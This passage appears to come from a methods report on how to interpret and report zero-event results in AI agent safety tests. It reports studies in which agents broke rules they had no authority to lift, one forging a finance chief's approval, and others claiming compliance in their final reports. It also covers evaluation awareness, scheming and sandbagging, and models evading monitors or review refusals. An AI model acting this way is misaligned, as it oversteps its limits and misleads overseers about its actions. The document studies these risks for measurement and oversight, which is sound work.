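None of these studies tested its method on long runs of a language-model agent. ALE's evidence comes from short pieces of code, and Jones and colleagues used single answers and multiple-choice questions. SCARCE's attacks lasted up to 20 turns, but it scored one chat response at a time. Schwarzer and Niekum tested an agent, but it was a small program that moved around a grid and avoided traps. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work.

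Importance sampling is much less stable on long runs. Yang and colleagues explain that an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the probabilities in each ratio differ by 1 percent, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 20,000 after 1,000 tokens. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. Yang and colleagues tested their own version of the method on short texts from two small models.

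Staged methods require the team to save a run partway through and restart it many times. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes this for simulated networks, where the software can store everything needed for a restart. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts coding agents by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and discarding any run whose results don't match the recorded ones. The paper uses this technique to find where a run went wrong, but the team could also use it to estimate rates. Some tests of multi-step tasks also start agents from prepared intermediate states. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests don't check whether those states match the ones agents reach in use.

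The main difficulty with extrapolating from extreme inputs is the amount of agent time it takes. To measure probabilities by repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each prompt. Repeating each of the hypothetical team's 40 runs 100 times would take 24,000 agent-hours. Restarting from a saved state just before each decision would take less time, but the saved state would have to include everything from earlier in the run that affects the result.

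### Labelling an estimate beside a direct count

The direct count should come first, with its own upper limit, and the estimate should follow on a separate line that names the method and its main assumption. For the invented team, the entry might read:

*Direct count: 0 auto-resolutions in 200 decisions (95% upper limit 1.49%, assuming independent decisions). Model-based estimate: 1 in 30,000 decisions, extrapolated from an amplified model. On five earlier versions with countable rates, the method was within a factor of three four times and eight times too low once. The estimate excludes timers and connection faults.*

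The record on earlier versions is more informative than a statistical interval alone. Reichherzer and colleagues note that their intervals can't account for kinds of failure absent from the amplified sample, and this caused some of the largest errors in their tests. The team therefore shouldn't call the top of such an interval an upper limit without adding that it depends on the method's assumptions.

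A direct count can show that an estimate is much too high. Suppose the method gave a rate of 3 percent, but a test of 200 independent decisions recorded no events. At that rate, the chance of recording none would be 0.2 percent, so either the estimate or the scoring would probably be wrong. The count can't confirm an estimate as low as one in 30,000, because an agent with ten times that rate would record no events almost as often.

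## Applying the result to real use

The invented team's upper limit of 1.49 percent applies to decisions like the 200 it tested. It also limits how often the agent will settle customers' decisions only if the team adds an assumption linking those decisions to the tested ones. Kaur names three conditions for drawing a conclusion about deployment from a test: the test needs enough trials, its inputs have to represent those in deployment, and a pass has to reflect more than familiarity with the test items. Running more trials helps only with the first condition.

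### How far the limit carries over

Suppose 95 percent of the decisions that customers' agents face resemble the ones in the test, and the other 5 percent are of a kind the team never tried, such as approving a payment. The team has no data on payments, so for all it knows the agent approves every one of them. The upper limit for customers' decisions as a whole is then

0.95 × 1.49% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.4%

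With 20,000 clean decisions instead of 200, it would still be just over 5 percent.

A test can also cover every kind of decision but in the wrong proportions. Suppose 180 of the 200 test decisions were choices between databases and 20 were requests to delete a folder, while customers' agents face equal numbers of each. Based on the 20 deletions alone, the upper limit on the rate at which the agent settles deletions is 13.9 percent. The results are therefore consistent with an agent that settles 13.9 percent of deletions and no database choices, which would settle about 7 percent of customers' decisions.

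The team can avoid both problems by drawing its test decisions at random from customers' logs. If that isn't possible, it can argue that its test was at least as hard as customers' use in every way that matters, so the limit still applies even though the conditions differ. The strength of that argument depends on how well the team knows what makes the behaviour more likely.

Simulated environments need such an argument too. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated smart-home tasks with the same tasks on real devices. The simulator passed all 240 trials involving lights, which by itself would give an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the failure rate. A camera pointed at the real lights caught 42 failures, each shorter than a second, that a check of the lights' final state could not detect. If each failure came from a different trial, the real rate was 17.5 percent.

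*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls for statistical or formal links between claims about simulations and claims about the real world. Zhan and colleagues built such a link. They used measured trials to predict which simulated passes would fail on real devices, and fixed the predictions before checking them. The predictions beat a simpler baseline in all 11 held-out sessions.

### Unfinished-Bench

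Lee and colleagues measured how much a change in working conditions can matter. In each of the 97 scenarios in Unfinished-Bench, a user gives an agent an ordinary office task and leaves. The agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The people who could approve an exception are away throughout, and the agent can't message them, so it can comply only by stopping and reporting. An agent that pays without the second signature has in effect made a decision that was still pending.

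Lee and colleagues varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was pushed to persist. The rule was either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In the runs with persistence, the opening instructions told the agent not to stop until the work was fully done, and if it stopped early, the harness sent it a reminder to continue, up to six times. Each reminder was labeled as automatic and not from the user.

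Across 12 open models and 13,968 runs, including controls, the average violation rates were:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

With persistence, agents committed 98.3 percent of their violations of document rules after the harness had shown them the rule, so they had not overlooked the documents. In one run, the model Muse Glimmer 30B needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory return. It added a false note that the finance chief had approved the return by email, then submitted the return.

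Half of the extra violations under persistence came before the first reminder, when the agent had only the opening instructions. Reminders with the label but no instruction to continue made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the wording seems to matter more than the extra turns. Persistence nearly doubled the typical number of tool calls per run, from 22 to 41, so some of the extra violations may come from agents having more chances to break a rule.

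A fairly low rate of rule-breaking under mild conditions did not guarantee a low rate under harsher ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke 5.7 percent of document rules without persistence and 14.4 percent with it, while GLM 5.3's rate rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 percent.

Some runs complied with the rule only because the model didn't act. Without persistence, the small model gpt-oss-20b used none of the work tools in 19 percent of runs with a document rule. It broke the rule in 59.8 percent of all such runs. Assuming it couldn't break the rule without using a tool, it did so in about 74 percent of the runs where it used one. Even without a rule, it carried out the action in only 64 percent of runs, while most other models did so in around 90 percent.

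A company that relied on the agents' final reports would have missed most of the violations. Lee and colleagues used a model to judge the reports from 178 runs with a violation. In 60, the agent claimed to have complied, in 49 it described the action without calling it a violation, and in 2 it left the action out. The other 67 disclosed the violation, 43 of them with a justification.

### Zeros from a milder test

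A team that tested only rules stated by the user, without persistence, would have recorded several zeros. The table shows these zeros next to the results for document rules with persistence. The upper limits are calculated as if every run were independent.

| Runs | Milder test | Upper limit | Harsher test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 194 | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 194 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
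| GLM 5.3 | 0 of 194 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| All 12 models, weakening security | 0 of 312 | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| All 12 models, bypassing restrictions | 0 of 336 | 0.9% | 50.9% |

The three individual models had identical clean records, so a tester could not have predicted from those records that Qwen's would hold up worst. The last two rows are more alarming. Dependence between runs of the same scenario doesn't explain the gap, because even if each of the 13 or 14 scenarios in a category counted as a single trial, the upper limit would be about 20 percent, far below the rate under harsher conditions.

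Changing the persistence instructions alone could turn a null result into a positive one. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no violations in 26 runs that tested document rules about security, but it had six with persistence instructions.

Every scenario forces a conflict between the task and a rule, so these percentages don't predict how often an agent would break rules in an ordinary office. If one real task in 200 contains such a conflict and the agent breaks the rule in half of those cases, it will break a rule in one task in 400. Lee and colleagues also tested only one harness and no proprietary models. Their results are more useful as a guide to what a test has to include. The invented team should find out where its customers write down which decisions belong to a human, and whether they tell the agent to keep going until it has finished. If the test prompt listed those decisions but customers list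 them in a project file, the team can't claim its test was at least as hard as real use.

### From one attempt to many

Customers use an agent more than once, so a small risk per decision can add up even when the test matches deployment perfectly. At the team's upper limit of 1.49 percent per decision, an agent that faces 50 independent decisions has a 53 percent chance of settling at least one.

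The calculation is more complicated when harm takes several steps. Testers often divide such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and record whether it succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a record with no successes, which they call a clean sheet, from a published test in which two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing all four might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

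If the four milestones are equally hard, the highest success rate *p* that fits 40 failures is given by

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 8.8%

The chance of passing all four in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. The outcome over many attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone, depends on how a failure affects the agent.

- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In *B* attempts, such a streak can end in *B* − 3 places, so the chance of completion is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the number to 185.
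- If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs any four successes. The chance is 0.8 percent after 10 attempts and 1.2 percent after 11, so the same record supports only 10 attempts. After 185 attempts, this agent would almost certainly have finished.

Whether an agent's progress carries over between attempts often depends on the software around it. A harness that wipes the agent's workspace after every failure removes its progress, while one that lets the agent keep notes, files or login details may preserve it. If a team adds persistent memory to its product, its null result could therefore stop supporting most of the conclusions it supported before, even if the agent is no better at any single step.

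Both numbers assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and that every attempt counts towards the total. They also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test. This last assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures, or if a prepared state is harder to work from than the states an agent reaches by itself.

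It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose the agent finds an administrator's password in 8.8 percent of deployments and then succeeds at every step, but fails at every step in the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a success rate of 8.8 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.8 percent chance of passing both on the first try, but the true chance is 8.8 percent.

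### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. This problem affects only claims about the model's own choices, since a timer or a dropped connection can't detect a test.

Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each proprietary family did best. The method affects these scores. For example, about 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written them. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked,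 not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2 percent when it described the situation as real. The models were therefore marginally safer when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader, so these averages don't support the paper's conclusion that test results overstate safety in use. Some models changed much more than the average. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

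*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of the compliance gap, a standard measure of whether models act differently when they think they are being observed. Only five of the 25 models studied had a gap of more than 1 percent. However, Bharadwaj describes research by the company Goodfire and UK AISI which found that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that directly altered models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Li and colleagues note that a model could even behave worse in a test if it believes the environment is a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

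A team can't apply a standard correction for test recognition, but it can check how much its result depends on runs in which the model mentioned a test. Suppose the model's written reasoning mentions a test in 15 of the invented team's 40 runs. The other 25 runs contain 125 decisions, which give an upper limit of 2.4 percent.

That limit covers runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but the model may still have suspected one. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use. If the team's model recognised all 40 runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, the team has no evidence about how it would behave when it believed the work was real.

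The team could also compare results with and without obvious signs that the agent is being tested. But if no events are recorded in either condition, the comparison can rule out only a large difference. It would work better on an earlier version of the agent that does settle some decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

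### Whether failed tests show inability

Developers sometimes use null results to argue that a model cannot do something, which is a stronger claim than that it did not. Google DeepMind did this in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both, so Google DeepMind concluded that the model almost certainly could not cause such harm.

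For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. They weighed the test results using likelihood-ratio reasoning, expressed in words instead of numbers. They judged that the model's failures moderately supported the claim that it doesn't reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

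The tests of situational awareness overlapped. In nine of the 11, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the suite as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly, even if it understood its situation well.

The other main reason was that the tests covered less than the deployed system. They mostly examined the model by itself in single sessions. In use, a harness might supply information the model would otherwise have to work out, and memory could let the model build up knowledge over many sessions. A model that fails because it lacks information may succeed once the harness provides that information.

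Two of the criticisms are more demanding. The reviewers fault Google DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, which no set of behavioural tests could prove. They also hold the argument to the standard for a release decision, although they aren't sure Google DeepMind used it for one. Their distinction between the two claims doesn't depend on either criticism.

The invented team's agent can obviously delete a folder, so the team doesn't need to show that it can't. But if the team wants to claim that the agent can't get around the permission system, it is making the same kind of argument as Google DeepMind. The team would then need to test the whole product, with the memory and tools that customers will have, and show that the agent was seriously trying to get around the system.

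### When a change ends a result's validity

A test result applies only to the model, harness and settings tested. However, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) criticises evaluation frameworks for rarely linking a specific version of an agent to the behaviour testers checked and the limits within which they checked it.

Not every change cancels the whole result. The invented team can ask which routes to an auto-resolution the change could affect.

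| Change | Results the team can keep | Results it needs to replace |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Timers and connections, if the model can't influence them | The model's own decisions |
| New instructions | Timers and connections, if the instructions don't configure them | The model's own decisions |
| New tool or wider permissions | Routes that don't involve the tool or permission | Decisions the agent could now settle in a new way |
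| New harness version | Routes whose code and inputs are unchanged | All other routes, including the model's decisions if it receives different text |
| Longer sessions or different customers | Results for the old conditions | Results for the new ones |

The conditions in the second column matter. In Codex, the model can set a time limit on a question, so a new model could bring back automatic answers without any change to the harness. Unfinished-Bench shows that a few sentences telling an agent to finish its work can more than double its rate of violations.

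The software can also change quickly. Claude Code's question timer was on by default for only about two days. A test that ended the day before the timer appeared would have been out of date the next day, and a test run while it was on would soon have overstated the problem. The team should record the exact versions it tested and turn off automatic updates during the test. If customers' copies update automatically, the team should at least check each update quickly, for example by leaving one question of each kind open for longer than any timer it knows about.

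New evidence can weaken a result even if the agent stays the same. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty following disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The invented team would be in a similar position if another company reported that its agent had settled decisions through a route the team had never considered.

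Google DeepMind intended its safety case to cover a model's immediate successors for about four months. The external reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable, while the company was improving some of the abilities it had argued the model lacked. They recommended writing down in advance which events require a new assessment, including model updates, jumps in capability and wider deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents.

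### Adding exposure after release

The reviewers also want developers to collect data during use and update their estimate of the remaining risk with it. For a null result, this has a major advantage over more laboratory testing because the data come from real customers. The team no longer has to assume that its test resembles customers' work, only that future use will resemble past use.

Suppose customers' agents raise 5,000 pending decisions in the first month and monitoring finds no auto-resolutions. The team should count how many decisions stayed open for each length of time, because a decision that a user answers after two minutes provides no evidence about what the agent would do in the third minute. Users answer most questions quickly, so an upper limit of 0.06 percent, calculated from all 5,000 decisions, would not apply to longer waits.

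| Open for at least | Decisions | Upper limit on auto-resolution within that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 hour | 300 | 1.0% |
| 6 hours | 50 | 5.8% |
| 72 hours | 5 | 45% |

After a month of real use, the team would have less evidence about six-hour waits than its original test provided. It could combine the 50 decisions with the 200 from the laboratory to get a limit of 1.2 percent, but only if the agent hasn't changed in any relevant way and the two sets of decisions carry similar risks. The limits in the table also assume that decisions are independent and that users' reply times are unrelated to the risk. The second assumption could be wrong if users reply fastest when they see the agent starting to go ahead without them.

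Monitoring probably misses more events than laboratory scoring does, because nobody has listed in advance which decisions belong to the customer. The team can plant known events to measure the difference, and correct its limits as it did for the test. The team can also record near misses, such as when the permission system blocks an attempt to delete a folder. Near misses are likely to be more common than completed auto-resolutions, so they may reveal a problem while the main count is still zero.

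User reports are another source of evidence, as they were for Claude Code's question timer. But users can only report problems they notice, and someone who returns to a finished job may never learn that the agent answered a question on their behalf.

Gathering evidence this way means that the first event happens to a customer. The team can reduce the damage by starting with a few customers and easily reversible decisions, then extending the agent's permissions as the record grows. Evidence from reversible decisions may not carry over to irreversible ones, though, since a model may be more likely to choose a file name without asking than to delete a database without asking. Before each extension, the team would need to see the agent handle some decisions of the new kind without an event, in a sandbox if real use would be too dangerous.

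## Writing the report

The hypothetical team now has its counts, its upper limits and a list of conditions the test didn't cover. It has to present them in a report that a customer will skim and an engineer will want to check.

### A template for a timed null result

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a laboratory fills in once for each kind of harm and each model before it uses a null result in a safety case. The table adapts the fields that matter most to the invented team.

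| Field | The invented team's entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Auto-resolution, in the wording fixed before the test (attached) |
| Procedure | 5 ordinary pending decisions per run, nobody answers, no attempt to provoke the event |
| Trial unit | One pending decision, chosen before the test |
| Exact counts | 0 events in 200 decisions; 0 of 40 runs with an event |
| Dependence | 5 decisions share each run; correlation unknown |
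| Upper limit (95%) | 1.49% per decision if independent, 2.4% if the correlation is 0.3; 7.2% per run |
| Positive control for scoring | 18 of 20 planted events caught, no clean copies flagged |
| Upper limit allowing for missed events | 2.7% per decision if independent; 13% per run |
| Positive control for the procedure | Not measured |
| Claim licensed | An upper limit for six-hour waits under these conditions |

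Only the 13 percent figure is new. It is 8.8 percent, the limit for 40 runs at 97.5 percent confidence, divided by 0.68, the lowest detection sensitivity that fits the planted events at the same confidence. It is the team's most cautious result because it allows for missed events and does not assume that decisions in the same run are independent.

The team entered "not measured" because it never ran its whole procedure on a model known to settle decisions, or on one known to be acceptable. Laboratories already hold the counts the template needs, but Kaur's claim that they hold all the data is optimistic about the two rates that such runs would measure. Kaur concedes in the same paper that the rate for an acceptable model is hard to estimate, and suggests reporting an upper bound instead. This is cautious because it can only make a clean result look weaker.

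In the last field, Kaur has laboratories state the strongest claim their sample size supports. With 200 independent decisions, the team can claim to have halved the odds of a 1 percent rate against a 0.5 percent rate, but not that an agent with a 1 percent rate had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. If the correlation within runs is 0.3, the team can't make either claim.

None of Kaur's fields concerns time, so a timed test needs a second set of fields. The harness details in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

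| Field | The invented team's entry |
|---|---|
| Observation window | 6 hours per run |
| Longest run | 6 hours |
| Clock | Wall-clock time on a real network; number of steps per run attached |
| Total exposure | 240 agent-hours; 1,200 decision-hours |
| How runs ended | All 40 stopped at the time limit with 5 decisions open; none crashed, none excluded |
| Timers crossed | 30-minute command limit, 1-hour idle limit |
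| Timers and changes not crossed | 24-hour login expiry, restarts, context summaries |
| Versions and settings | Exact model and harness versions; question timer off, automatic updates off, no memory between runs |
| Intended deployment | Unattended weekends of 72 hours |
| Untested horizon | Hours 6 to 72 |
| Not measured | Dropped connections, payment approvals |
| Retest when | The model, harness, settings or intended deployment changes |

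The window and the longest run are the same here, but they differ when every run finishes early. If a team allows 24 hours per run but its agent always finishes within two, reporting only the 24-hour window would mislead readers.

The rows about timers take the most work because filling them in means reading the harness's code and settings. Gaps are also easiest to spot in these rows. The tester who gave each Claude Code question only 50 seconds would have had to write "60-second question timer" under "not crossed", and readers would have seen that the zero didn't apply to longer waits.

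Readers can't judge how much the untested horizon matters unless the report also describes the intended deployment. If the team's customers only left the agent alone over lunch, the same test would cover all the time horizons that mattered to them.

### Four ways to word the same finding

*"The agent does not auto-resolve decisions."*

No count can support a claim this broad. The sentence also attributes something to the agent that may be due to one setting in the surrounding software.

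*"The agent auto-resolved 0% of decisions."*

A reported rate of "0%" describes the record accurately, but it doesn't distinguish zero events in 5 decisions, with an upper limit of 45 percent, from zero in 5,000, with an upper limit of 0.06 percent. Adding decimals makes this worse, because "0.00%" suggests a large test even when the result was zero in 5. One event in 50,000 decisions also rounds to 0.00 percent, so the reader can't be sure that the count was zero.

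*"With 95 percent confidence, the agent auto-resolves fewer than 1.5 percent of decisions."*

This version may do the most harm, because it looks rigorous. It leaves out the six-hour limit, so a customer will apply it to a run that lasts a weekend. It also omits the versions tested, so people can go on quoting it after an update has made it obsolete. The 1.5 percent figure holds only if the five decisions in a run are independent and the scorers caught everything, but they missed two of the 20 planted events.

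*"In 40 six-hour runs on our laboratory network, the agent and its harness settled none of 200 pending decisions without a human's answer. If the decisions are independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate within six hours is 2.7 percent, allowing for events our scorers may have missed. We did not test longer waits, dropped connections or restarts. Exact versions and settings are in the appendix."*

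This wording includes the counts, the limit, the window, the conditions and the assumption that most affects the limit. A team that didn't want to assume independence could instead report the figure of 13 percent of runs.

Abstracts, table cells and headlines can keep the parts of the result that would change a reader's decision. An abstract could say: "We recorded no auto-resolutions in 200 decisions left open for six hours (95% upper limit 2.7%, assuming independence)." In a table cell, "0/200 in 6 h (≤2.7%)" is enough if a note gives the assumption. A headline has no room for an upper limit, but it can include the count and the window: "AI agent left all 200 test decisions to humans for six hours."

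### How current documents report zeros

Few public documents give enough information to reconstruct even the table cell. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. None of the nine disclosures described how much the trials depended on each other.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a much larger collection. It used purpose-built software to gather about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. About 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a result, the outside organisations had provided 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers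 none. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7 percent of the fields in the paper's schema.

These figures depend on what the software could extract, and it may have missed settings that a laboratory did publish. The paper also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, a finding that matters more for zeros. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases. A reader who sees a zero from a single source should therefore not assume that a second team would also get zero.

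*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments of AI companies as of December 2025 and describes public reporting as sparse and inconsistent. Companies sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, which makes it hard to ask them questions. The public usually can't tell exactly what conditions a test used, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described several tests without giving their results, and found some cases of the same omission in Anthropic's 150-page document.

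OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, report some zeros carefully and others without supporting detail. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra "in 0% of cases". The post gives no counts, but a table lists Sol's rate as 48.2 percent, which requires at least 56 cases. If both models faced the same cases and the score is a simple proportion, the upper limit on Astra's rate is at most 5.2 percent, and the drop from Sol's rate is too large to be explained by luck.

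The same calculation gives a much less certain answer for another zero. According to OpenAI, Astra "never attempted" to get around a refusal by Auto-Review, a system that checks the agent's actions. The test was demanding because OpenAI had deliberately made the reviewer possible to evade and the task impossible to finish otherwise. The table gives rates of 0.00 percent for Astra and 0.29 percent for Sol, but it omits the number of runs, which would have shown how strong the evidence is. The smallest test that fits Sol's figure has 339 runs, with Sol trying to get around a refusal in one of them. In a test of that size, a model no better than Sol would score zero more than a third of the time. If there were 10,000 runs, Sol tried about 29 times, and Astra's zero is strong evidence of improvement.

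A note under the tables raises another doubt. It describes all scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest across settings for how long the model reasons. Taken literally, this means Astra scored zero at every setting, which strengthens the result. But if OpenAI picked the best score, as it presumably did for the capability tests, the zero comes from the most favorable setting, and Astra may have done worse at others.

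According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added six days after publication that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. The log also records corrected scores and revised tests, with dates. Any team that publishes a result of zero should keep such a log, because the result can go out of date even if it was correct when published.

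Elsewhere in the card's summary, OpenAI reports that it has "not seen evidence" of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the search could have found hidden reasoning. It might have missed it, since OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Testing the search on a positive control, such as a model trained to hide its reasoning in this way, would show whether the search works.

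A summary can also state a null finding in terms that can't be counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its opening summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". "New" means that properties known from earlier models may still be present, and another reader might not find the same properties "concerning". The phrase works as an overall judgement of many tests, but it can't be given an upper limit, so a reader who wants one has to go back to the separate tests.

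*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic document. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but finds some verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. One reason is that the evaluating models came mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If a model scored a null result, the report should therefore name that model, and the invented team would add the name to the row on scoring.

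### Reports that handle a zero well

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, tested a program that checks, just before an agent acts, whether the action is still the one that was approved. The program allowed none of the 1,360 test inputs that it should have held back. Wang reports a 95 percent interval of 0 to 0.282 percent for this error rate, and warns in the same paragraph that the inputs are related to each other, are not an independent sample of real attacks, and can't establish an error rate in use. The program also made no errors on the 100 inputs that it should have allowed, and Wang gives the wider interval for these, up to 3.7 percent. Crashes and invalid answers would have stayed in the denominators but would not have counted as correct refusals.

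The warning matters because the 1,360 inputs come from only 68 scenarios, each adapted to four settings, such as payments and email, and then repeated five times with different identifiers. If each scenario counted once, the same formula would give an upper end of 5.3 percent, about 19 times the 0.282 percent Wang reports. Wang would have done better to print both figures, because a reader in a hurry will remember the lower one.

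Wang also ran the same inputs through deliberately weakened versions of the policy. A version that didn't check whether the action matched the approval let through 140 of the 1,360, and one that didn't check whether the approval was still current let through 240. These weakened versions are positive controls because they show that the inputs can expose a faulty gate, at least for the faults Wang thought of.

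The census of medical notes by Fox and colleagues shows how to report errors that testers never looked for. They searched notes written by three commercial AI products for eleven kinds of error, and also ran one open search. They did not search specifically for two other kinds in their classification, wrong drug terminology and stigmatising language. In the caption of the results table, they state that these kinds "are not measured, which is not the same as zero". A blank or a zero in the table would have suggested that the products made no such errors. In the invented team's report, dropped connections also belong under "not measured", because the team never cut a connection.

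Fox and colleagues also show how misleading a zero from a small sample can be. They checked why their reviewers had rejected some suspected omissions. In a pilot of 15 rejections, none was made because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, but in the full check of 40, ten were. The pilot's upper limit would have been 18 percent, still below the 25 percent found later, so bad luck or a difference between the samples probably contributed. Even so, readers given "0 of 15, upper limit 18 percent" would have been much less surprised by the full check than readers given only "0%".

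Medicine has had written rules for reporting side effects in trials for two decades. Kaur recalls that early drug approvals relied on small trials with no observed side effects as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to larger trials with plans registered in advance. The current guideline for randomised trials, CONSORT Harms 2022, asks researchers to state explicitly when they observed no harmful events. It also asks them to describe how they looked, including whether they checked every patient for a given harm or recorded only what patients mentioned unprompted. Its 2004 predecessor criticised vague phrases such as "generally well tolerated", and "no concerning properties" is vague in a similar way.

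The guideline needs to be adapted for agent tests. A randomised trial has a comparison group, which shows how often the harm occurred without the drug. Most agent tests have nothing similar, though the positive control partly makes up for this. Software also changes faster than drugs do, so an agent report needs to include version numbers.

### Registering the plan and publishing the result

In most sciences, null results tend to go unpublished because discoveries are easier to publish and do more for a career. Navaie sees the same weakness in AI safety research and proposes a code requiring researchers to report all results, including null ones. A company testing its own product has the opposite incentive, because finding no events is good news for the company, and it may prefer to keep a batch containing an event private. The published record can therefore exaggerate or understate a danger,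 depending on who publishes.

Registration helps with both problems. If the invented team deposits a dated plan in a public registry before its first run, anyone can later ask what happened to the test and compare the plan with the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering an audit's questions, measures and success criteria before the auditors see any results, so that nobody can fit the criteria to the findings.

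Navaie's own survey of alignment papers shows how to report unfinished work under such a plan. Navaie had registered a sample of at least 30 papers, each coded by two people, but had results from only ten papers coded by one person. Navaie reports these results as a partial pilot, with intervals, and promises to keep the ten papers in the full sample and log any departures from the plan. That promise prevents Navaie from quietly dropping the pilot if the full study turns out differently.

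Fox and colleagues disclose a smaller departure from their plan. They prepared 45 items for a physician to check, but the physician stopped after 30. They report both numbers and explain that the items were in random order, so the 30 are still a random sample. If they had reported only the 30, readers would not have known to ask whether the physician stopped at a convenient moment.

No plan covers every case. Suppose the invented team finds, after the test, that in one run the agent reserved a server that only one of the two databases could use. The definition counts acting on one of the possible answers, but the team disagrees about whether a reservation that expires by itself counts as acting. It should report the results under both readings and explain when and why the question arose. Before correcting for missed events, the upper limit is 1.49 percent if the reservation doesn't count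 (no events) and 2.35 percent if it does (one event). This difference of 0.86 percentage points is small, and hiding the disputed case would damage the team's credibility more than reporting the higher limit.

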